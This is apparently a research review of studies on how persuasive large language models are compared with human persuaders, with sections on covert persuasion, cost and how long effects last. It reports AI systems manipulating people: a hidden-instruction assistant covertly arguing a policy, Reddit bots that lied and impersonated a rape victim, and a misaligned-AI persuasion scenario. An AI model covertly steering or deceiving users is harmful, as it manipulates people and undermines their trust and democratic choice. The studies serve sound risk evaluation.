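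Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human, a lead of 7.6 points for Claude. The lead was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (10.3 points) than when it argued for the right one (3.5 points).

The effect compared with no persuader can be worked out from the design, because the targets were right about as often as they were wrong. Someone working alone who gets 70% of the questions right would match 70% of the right targets and 30% of the wrong ones, or about half overall, and the same holds for any accuracy. Over that baseline, the human persuaders added about 10 points and Claude about 17.5. The same experiment can therefore be described as showing that Claude was nearly 8 points better than a paid human, or that it was almost twice as persuasive.

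### Expert persuaders

People who answer surveys for money are still amateurs at persuasion. The main evidence on professionals comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which the UK government's AI Security Institute funded and helped to carry out. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

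In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy before and after texting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

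The human persuaders had increasing amounts of skill and help:

- Random online workers, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants.
- Elite debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000.
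- Most of the same debaters after about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point.
- Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The AI outperformed every group. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

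| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI shifted participants' views by 13 to 14 points in every comparison, which made it almost three times as persuasive as a random online worker but only about 1.4 times as persuasive as a coached debater.

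The lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. On the same basis, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching seems to have narrowed the gap, but the debaters' one-point improvement was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each individual in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

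Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The interval, from −1.7 to 1.6, is narrow enough to be good evidence that the two were close to equal.

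The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Few people who deploy a chatbot would slow it down to human typing speed, but a fraudster who wanted to pass it off as a person might, because participants found the slower version more humanlike. The result suggests that the slower chatbot would be about as persuasive as a coached debater, which is still concerning.

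In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The ratio of these increases is 3.2, which the paper's abstract initially described as a nearly threefold advantage.

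That ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p) is more certain. Both figures describe the increase in donations, not the total. If people would have given 40p without any persuasion, the AI would have collected about 61p per person, 1.3 times the canvassers' 47p.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again. Among those who answered questions about their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

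The conversations took place in text, between strangers. The canvassers had presumably gained most of their experience by talking, so they may have been less persuasive when typing. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also prevented people from pasting in prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already trusts.

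### The meta-analysis that found parity

Six months earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The average standardized effect was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point (interval about −1 to 2). The lead over random online workers in the expert study was 8.2 points.

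The two results are compatible, because the meta-analysis mostly covers older models in a different format. Its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of its twelve comparisons, participants read a single static message. The speed test suggests that this format removes the AI's main advantage, writing quickly, because a human can spend an hour on a page without keeping the reader waiting.

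Hölbling and colleagues found some evidence that AI does worse relative to humans with single messages than in conversations. The difference was about half a standard deviation when they considered format, topic and model together. But they estimated five such effects from twelve results, and the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the analysis may fit noise.

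The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so the narrow interval around 0.02 describes the average of past studies and does not predict what the next one will find. A developer who cited that interval as evidence that a 2026 chatbot is no more persuasive than a person would be using the wrong comparison.

### Another model as the target

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some developers test persuasion on another model. In April 2026, xAI used MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed. One model, the attacker, has a secret codeword and tries to get a second model, the defender, to say it. The attacker can't say the word first. In xAI's version, the attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

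Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini that does not reason before answering. Its predecessor, Grok 4, won 13%. xAI argued that the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation and concluded from the poor result that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

This doesn't follow, because a model that fails at the game could still be good at persuading people. The game rewards steering a conversation towards a word without arousing suspicion, whereas the AI in the expert study seems to have succeeded by supplying a lot of claims.

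Some evidence suggests that this happens. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in the expert study, but the headline results are averages, so its own lead may have been smaller. The evidence for Grok 4 is more direct. It won only 13% of its games, yet in the immigration experiment it moved opinion 5.3 points more than the human advocate did.

The score also depends on the defender. OpenAI's o3-mini, tested without its safeguards, won 73% of its games with GPT-4o as the defender. We can't conclude that o3-mini is nine times as manipulative as Grok 4.20, because GPT-4o may have been easier to trick. xAI describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", but its results table leaves the human baseline for MakeMeSay blank, so there is no human score to compare with.

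A model can behave oddly when it plays the victim. In MakeMePay, a similar game, one model plays a con artist and the other plays a person who has just received $100. OpenAI found that o3-mini without its safeguards got a payment from GPT-4o in 79% of conversations, but extracted only 9% of the money. GPT-4o often gave small amounts, unlike a fraud victim who hands over their savings.

Evaluators can instruct a model to act more like a person, but then the result depends partly on the instructions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) uses a simulated person to study whether models will attempt to persuade people on harmful topics. The simulated person's prompt calls for a realistic level of scepticism and states that someone with a strong belief is unlikely to change it quickly. These instructions are reasonable for measuring attempts, which depend on what the persuader writes, but using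 them to measure how easily people change their minds would be circular, because the prompt already specifies part of the answer.

A low MakeMeSay score could be evidence about how well a model persuades people if models that did badly at the game also did badly in human experiments. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, GPT-4o ranked second with a simulated voter but ninth with real people, which is a reason not to assume this link.

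### Does beating the best humans mark danger?

Calling a model "superhuman" at persuasion means little unless the claim specifies which people it was compared with. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, announced in his newsletter *Import AI 414* that "superpersuasion is here" when Claude outperformed the paid quiz persuaders. A year later, in *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) used "superpersuasion" again when AI outperformed debaters and canvassers.

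One argument for setting the threshold at the level of the best human persuaders is that the need for skilled labour has always limited propaganda and fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues write that scams and targeted influence campaigns have needed human workers, who are in short supply. If a model persuades better than experts, a campaign can replace its professional persuaders, at least in text, and a group that could never have afforded them can get the same skills.

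There is also reason to look more closely at a model that is more persuasive than the best human persuader. Our knowledge of how well juries, voters and bank customers resist persuasion comes from their dealings with other people, so it is a less reliable guide to how well they would resist such a model. This does not mean that serious harm begins at that point.

The argument from scarce labour supports a threshold below expert performance. A fraudulent call centre only needs callers who are good enough, and a model that matches them removes the shortage of workers long before it can beat a champion debater. Developers who wait until a model outperforms experts will respond too late to this kind of harm.

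Cost makes the problem worse, because a model could be far less persuasive than a human and still change minds more cheaply. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 and moved opinion by 6.9 points. If a conversation with a model cost 10p, the model would match the canvassers for each pound spent by moving opinion just 0.02 points. Even if canvassers cost a tenth as much, it would need to move opinion by only 0.2 points. This leaves out the cost of finding people willing to talk, which may be the real limit for both.

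Without the model, most people would have seen an advertisement or nothing at all, rather than spent a quarter of an hour with a champion debater. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly write that the effect of AI persuasion on society depends on what it displaces. They add that the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. Comparing the model with experts can therefore understate what it adds to a mass campaign.

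A threshold at expert level could also be too strict. Current models have arguably passed it, yet the UK AI Security Institute has so far seen little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect, but it suggests that persuasive skill alone does not produce the harm.

The threshold would also have to specify whether speed counts. Over a whole conversation, the AI beat the coached debaters by about four points, but it tied with them when typing time and message length were the same. Speed should count if the concern is how a deployed chatbot affects people, since a deployed chatbot is fast.

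Expert persuaders are the right comparison when the realistic alternative to a model is a skilled human, as when the targets are the powerful decision-makers in the European Code. A foreign government would already assign its best people to such a target, so a model adds only its lead over them. The nearest available measurement is the lead of four to six points over debaters and canvassers, although the participants had no advisers to consult and little to lose by changing their minds.

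## From a survey conversation to ordinary life

Google DeepMind's odds ratio and the results of the GPT-4 debates and the contest with expert persuaders all come from paid participants. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in separating receiving a message from accepting it, since people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who have already received the message.

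Persuasion experiments have generally found larger effects than researchers see in everyday life. This problem predates AI, and the psychologist Carl Hovland was trying to reconcile experiments on attitude change with surveys of it in 1959. The gap has several possible explanations, and how much each one matters depends on the kind of harm.

### Two large survey studies

The best evidence on what makes a chatbot persuasive comes from a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 models on 707 UK political issues with 76,977 participants. Training and instructions mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points on the 100-point scale (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added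 less than half a point.

The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

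Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5. The average combination they tested moved people by 9.4. A developer that tests one set of instructions could therefore measure much less persuasion than a determined user would get from the same model.

The study also compared conversations with a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversations were 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, but they also take more of a person's time.

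The second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), concerns candidates instead of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. According to Simon, the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video ads do, and much of the effect again came from relevant facts. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads.

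Chen and colleagues did not find this advantage when they tested chatbots and real campaign ads in the same experiment. Their 5,267 participants considered immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the ads had almost identical effects on the share who supported each position, and the ads did slightly better on a five-point scale. Newer models have since beaten an ad of this kind in the immigration experiment with four frontier models, so the age of the model may explain part of the disagreement.

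### Getting people to talk

Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop after two messages without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People therefore seem to find these conversations tolerable. However, the participants had already sat down to do a paid survey, while a campaign has to reach people who are doing something else.

In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 1%. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

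Chen and colleagues got a similar yield from an ad on Meta's platforms, even though they offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. An hour of texting is much more demanding than two messages, but all three efforts lost around 98% or 99% of people at the first step.

More campaigns are experimenting with AI texting anyway. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a congressional candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but uses chatbots to text voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting industry expect AI to bring a revolution, while others think political texts are annoying no matter who writes them.

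Users of a popular chatbot start the conversations, so the company that runs it doesn't have this difficulty, but it does have to get its message into conversations about other topics.

### The eight-week field experiment

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, during which people got used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

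- 1,422 people spent eight weeks with a version that had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version throughout.
- 632 people used the ordinary version, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that overtly argued against their view.

The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which 28% did at least once. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held ten conversations, and they could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers wanted to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, so they chose basic income, which few Americans have firm opinions about and which relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

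The hidden instruction allowed the model to mention basic income once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Few conversations offered an opening, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

People the model was steering towards basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those it was steering away had 1.8. Overall, that is about two conversations out of 65 per person. The model did not always argue its assigned side. By the researchers' stricter count, it did so in 1.2 conversations per person, and 56% of the group never had such a conversation.

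The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Velez and colleagues preregistered a test for movement towards the assistant's side only, and on that test the covert effect in standard deviations is statistically significant (p = 0.025). But the lower end of the interval is practically zero, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. The shift in the hypothetical vote is not significant, but its interval includes three points, which would be enough to reverse a close referendum. The experiment therefore shows that covert persuasion was far weaker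 than overt persuasion, but it can't show that covert persuasion was harmless.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Many people in the covert group never heard the argument, which lowers the average effect. To correct for this, Velez and colleagues divided the effect by 0.51, the increase in the share of survey respondents who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The result is 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136) for people who heard the argument because of the hidden instruction, still less than a fifth of the overt effect.

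More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion much. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would offer. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the views of those with the most openings shifted no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to the subject. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

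Timing probably explains some of the rest. The survey measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. These people may have differed from the others in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

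If the overt effect had faded over a month as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14. The overt conversation would then have been four times, rather than ten times, as effective as eight weeks of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure both effects again four weeks later, but cancelled that survey because the covert effect was so small.

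An earlier test on the same platform, in July 2026, makes it harder to conclude that covert persuasion doesn't work. The researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction for any conversation about social media, either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss the topic with it. The one-sided instruction moved views by 0.17 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.24) compared with the balanced one, about five times the covert effect on basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer significant after nine.

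The users in that test did not know what the assistant was trying to do, so secrecy alone can't explain the weak result for basic income. The difference seems to be that social media was the subject of the conversation. A company that wanted to influence people covertly might therefore do better by slanting its answers to questions people already ask than by bringing up a subject of its own. Velez and colleagues instead saw the test as closer to a survey experiment, because they had told participants what to talk about.

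Such a company would have more opportunities on some subjects than on others. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. It found that 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

### What the researchers concluded

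Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. To have a large effect, a company would have to make its chatbot raise political topics more often or argue harder, which users or outside auditors would be more likely to notice. They cite Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

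Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (all by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). However, they didn't use it significantly less during the experiment. The overt chatbot was far more obvious, with ratings for trying to persuade that were 1.55 standard deviations higher than those of a neutral chat. It still changed people's minds, so being noticed doesn't prevent persuasion within a single conversation, though it may be a problem for a company that wants its customers to come back.

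The experiment may overstate persuasion in ordinary life in some ways and understate it in others. Basic income is an easier target than a polarised issue such as abortion, and the payments and added features created extra openings for persuasion. On the other hand, the researchers relied on a short instruction and did not train the model to be persuasive or feed it biased sources. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They were also an unusual group, since only 4,423 people enrolled after the researchers sent nearly five million invitations.

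### How quickly effects fade

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation. In the few that measured them again later, the effects had shrunk, but not at a steady rate.

| Experiment | Time until the later survey | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media test by Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 58% |
| UK political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
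| Immigration, Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Social media test by Velez and colleagues | 9 weeks | 16% (not significantly different from zero) |
| UK policy, the study of expert persuaders | 5–10 months | 15% |

If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months. The study with debaters and canvassers found that 15% remained after five months or more. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and topics, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Applying the first month's rate of loss to every later month will probably underestimate the effect that remains at the end of a long campaign.

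How much of the effect persists also depends on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's persuasiveness on immigration with 5,198 people. After five weeks, 57% of the effect remained on an average of three questions. On one of those questions, about lower college fees for illegal immigrants, the same conversations first raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that rise (38%) remained at the end.

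Some changes in belief may last longer. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that was still present two months later.

The fading of persuasive effects is reassuring for some harms and irrelevant to others. An election campaign that persuades people in June needs the effect to last until they vote in November, although a campaign that waits until the final week would lose much less of it. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim has sent the money.

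### People who argue back

In almost all of these experiments, each participant hears from only one side. In a contested election, both campaigns can use chatbots. If the chatbots are equally persuasive and reach the same voters, their effects should largely cancel out, and any remaining advantage would come from a better model or a wider reach. Rival messages could also be one reason effects fade. This doesn't protect the target of a fraud, who may hear no opposing message unless a bank or a relative steps in.

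People can also argue back themselves, but they may do so less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

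If that holds generally, a chatbot would be less persuasive when it passed itself off as a person. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in their immigration experiment, where Claude had the same effect whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human (a difference of 0.00 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03). Perhaps people argue about immigration out of conviction, whoever they are talking to, but argue about exercise mainly to win over the other person.

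### Opinions and actions

Changing an answer in a survey takes little effort, but a voter has to turn out and weigh the issue against everything else on the ballot.

The strongest evidence that AI can change behaviour is the donation experiment in the study of expert persuaders, where people gave away real money. Linch objects that the sums were fractions of a pound, so the result may not be much of a guide to larger decisions. That's a fair objection to applying the result to life savings, but a weaker one for small, frequent decisions such as signing a petition, where people give up about as little as they did in the experiment.

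### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues tried to combine reach and persuasion in a single figure, the cost per persuaded voter. This is the cost of getting a message to one person, divided by the share of people who change their minds as a result. They count a person as persuaded if that person supports a policy about a month later. They assumed this share to be 5% in a survey experiment, for both chatbots and videos.

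Recruiting people through ads on Meta's platforms cost an estimated $3.68 per conversation when the ads offered no payment. When they offered a dollar for taking part, the cost fell to $2.64 because more people responded. Recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39. Dividing these costs by 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation gives $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

For conventional campaigning, Chen and colleagues used YouTube video ads that viewers cannot skip. People pay less attention to an ad at home than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces the share of viewers persuaded from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. At 5 cents per viewing, that is $100 per persuaded voter.

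This caution came partly from earlier field experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) gathered 49 of them and found small effects. The researchers also cite evidence that experts overestimate how persuasive messages are.

But Chen and colleagues applied no such discount to the chatbot, and the comparison depends almost entirely on whether one is applied. The table shows the results of their calculation under different assumptions about how much of the survey effect remains in real life.

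| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video ad | Chatbot, Prolific | Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |

The published comparison uses the ad's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's costs from the top row, but the ad is far cheaper within any single row. Treating the two differently may be justified, since someone who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But if the median expert was right about ads, a chatbot would cost more even if its survey effect were not discounted. The cheapest chatbot conversations would cost less than ads only if less than about 2% of the ads' survey effect survived in ordinary life.

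Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and they noticed that people from Meta's platforms engaged with it less than people on Prolific. They also expected chatbots to be hard to scale up, because reaching every American on Prolific would yield only about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube ads would yield 21,000, even at the lowest expert estimate. Showing the paid Meta ad to half of all American adults would in theory yield 57,000, though the response rate is unlikely to hold up across 130 million people.

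Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the money went on finding people to talk to, so cheaper models would hardly change the result for a campaign. A company whose users already talk to its chatbot would pay only the 5 cents, or a dollar per persuaded voter, if it could persuade as many of them as a survey chatbot does. The basic income experiment suggests it couldn't persuade that many by slipping remarks into other conversations.

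### Why so little has shown up

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, we should see the effects by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Foreign propaganda has done no better. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some replied to their own posts because nobody else did.

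Tadepalli attributes this to the conditions of the experiments. Participants have agreed to listen, and they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says the hard part is getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The response rates to campaign texts support this explanation well, but the election result is weaker evidence for it. An AI-generated ad is not a conversation, so we can infer little about conversations from its failure. And if polls can miss by four points for other reasons, nobody could detect a one-point AI effect in the result. OpenAI can report only the propaganda operations it catches, which are presumably the clumsier ones.

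AI persuasion also seems to have worked in at least one case outside a survey. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich secretly posted replies by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. However, forum members had asked for counterarguments, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention. The case fits Simon's explanation and suggests that persuasion can work outside the laboratory once people are willing to listen.

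Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what people talk about. That is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects.

### What nobody has tested

The main reply to the sceptics is that studies have not covered the situations in which AI might be most persuasive. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form attachments to them, but they studied only a single conversation. The basic income experiment lasted longer, but its participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and they used it as a tool rather than a companion. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for two years might respond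 quite differently to its advice.

The covert effect was larger among participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than among the rest (0.021), but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.38). Even the larger effect is only a sixth of the effect of one overt conversation.

A provider's influence over all its users is also largely untested. Velez and colleagues simulated one version, a hidden instruction about a single policy. A provider could instead train a model to lean a certain way on many subjects, or favour some sources over others in its searches. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to detect it. That may be true of a crude slant, but it is less clear for one that consists mostly of omissions.

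*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about more advanced systems, goes further and describes an AI that reaches people through many channels at once. If a trusted assistant made a false claim, six other sources would support it, all of which trace back to the same AI, and the person would have no particular reason to be suspicious. In the basic income experiment, by contrast, participants could read about the policy elsewhere, and the assistant had no influence over what they found. The essay's scenario assumes no safeguards and rests on argument rather than measurement, but an experiment with one chatbot can't rule it out.

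Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is. After a release, developers can measure this reach from their conversation logs. Reach is much harder to estimate before a release, because it depends more on how people deploy a model than on the model itself. A model with the same score in a survey experiment could run a little-used app or the default assistant on a billion phones. A developer that wants to judge the danger in advance has to assume a reach, and should state that assumption.

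## Whose minds the numbers describe

An average effect describes the people who took part in the study. The same conversation with the same model could have a different effect on teenagers, pensioners or government ministers. A developer that uses the average to judge whether a model has reached a threshold therefore assumes that the people at risk would respond much as the participants did.

### Who joins an online panel

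Google DeepMind recruited the 610 people in its Gemini 3 Pro study through Prolific. Members of panels like this are adults who read and type comfortably and have the time and patience to finish a study. Researchers can set quotas so that a sample matches the country on age, sex and region, but quotas do little about the traits that keep people off a panel, so the sample can still include almost nobody who is too distressed to fill in a survey.

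The panel has no minors, although many use chatbots, and probably few people in a crisis such as a bereavement or a psychotic episode. Officials with unusual power have little reason to answer surveys for a few pounds. Heavy chatbot users may well be on the panel, but a study that gives them an unfamiliar bot doesn't test their relationship with their own.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* came closer to testing regular users. The researchers kept only people who used the assistant enough in the first four weeks, which left out those who tried it and lost interest. But average trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during those weeks.

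These gaps could make the measured effects too high or too low. Panel members may be warier than most people because they have taken part in many experiments, or more compliant because they want to please whoever is paying them.

### Three countries compared

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country they counted how many people changed or strengthened their beliefs and how many made each kind of commitment. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. The researchers conclude that findings from one country do not necessarily hold in another.

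The comparisons give weaker support for this than their number suggests, because they pooled everyone in a country, including people who had only read the information cards. If 30% of people in one country and 60% in another would sign a petition after reading the cards, and the model adds ten points in both, the pooled rates differ a lot even though the model's effect is the same. Pooling can also hide a difference in the model's effect. If 20% sign after reading the cards and 50% after talking with either version of the model, the pooled rate is 40%, the same as in a country where 40% sign whatever they see.

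The model's effect in each country is the difference between the model and the cards, and the study is small for comparing that effect across countries. Across the three countries, about 40% of people signed a petition that matched the model's goal after talking with the model, compared with 34% after reading the cards. By a rough calculation, the British and Indian effects would have to differ by about 12 points for the study to detect the difference four times in five. It would usually miss a difference of six points, which is as large as the average effect.

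The topics also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Americans considered public broadcasting, Medicaid work requirements and facial recognition. Health is a fairer comparison because the paper lists the same supplements for all three countries. On that topic, India differed from both other countries on all four outcomes.

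In both health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but made more commitments, including ones that cost money. A developer might have thought them the hardest or the easiest to influence, depending on whether it measured only opinions or only actions.

A British result is a reasonable first guess at what people in the United States will say and do in the experiment, but a poor one for India. It is still unclear whether the model's own effect differs between the countries. The largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6 in the British assessment of Gemini 3 Pro and 2.1 in the policy experiments across three countries. Nationality could explain some of that gap, but so could chance, because the 3.6 was the highest of several estimates from a small study.

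### Where people start

The same data show how much results depend on people's starting views. People who began opposed to the model's goal had to cross the midpoint to count as successes, and the rest had to strengthen their belief. An appendix defines strengthening more strictly than the main text does. Under its rule, people had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

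The table compares the cards with the model that had instructions to manipulate.

| Domain and starting view | Success after the cards | Success after the model | Percentage-point shift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, opposed | 31% | 49% | 18 | 2.10 |
| Policy, neutral or in agreement | 47% | 56% | 9 | 1.46 |
| Finance, opposed | 35% | 65% | 30 | 3.44 |
| Finance, neutral or in agreement | 17% | 49% | 32 | 4.76 |
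| Health, opposed | 46% | 55% | 9 | 1.42 |
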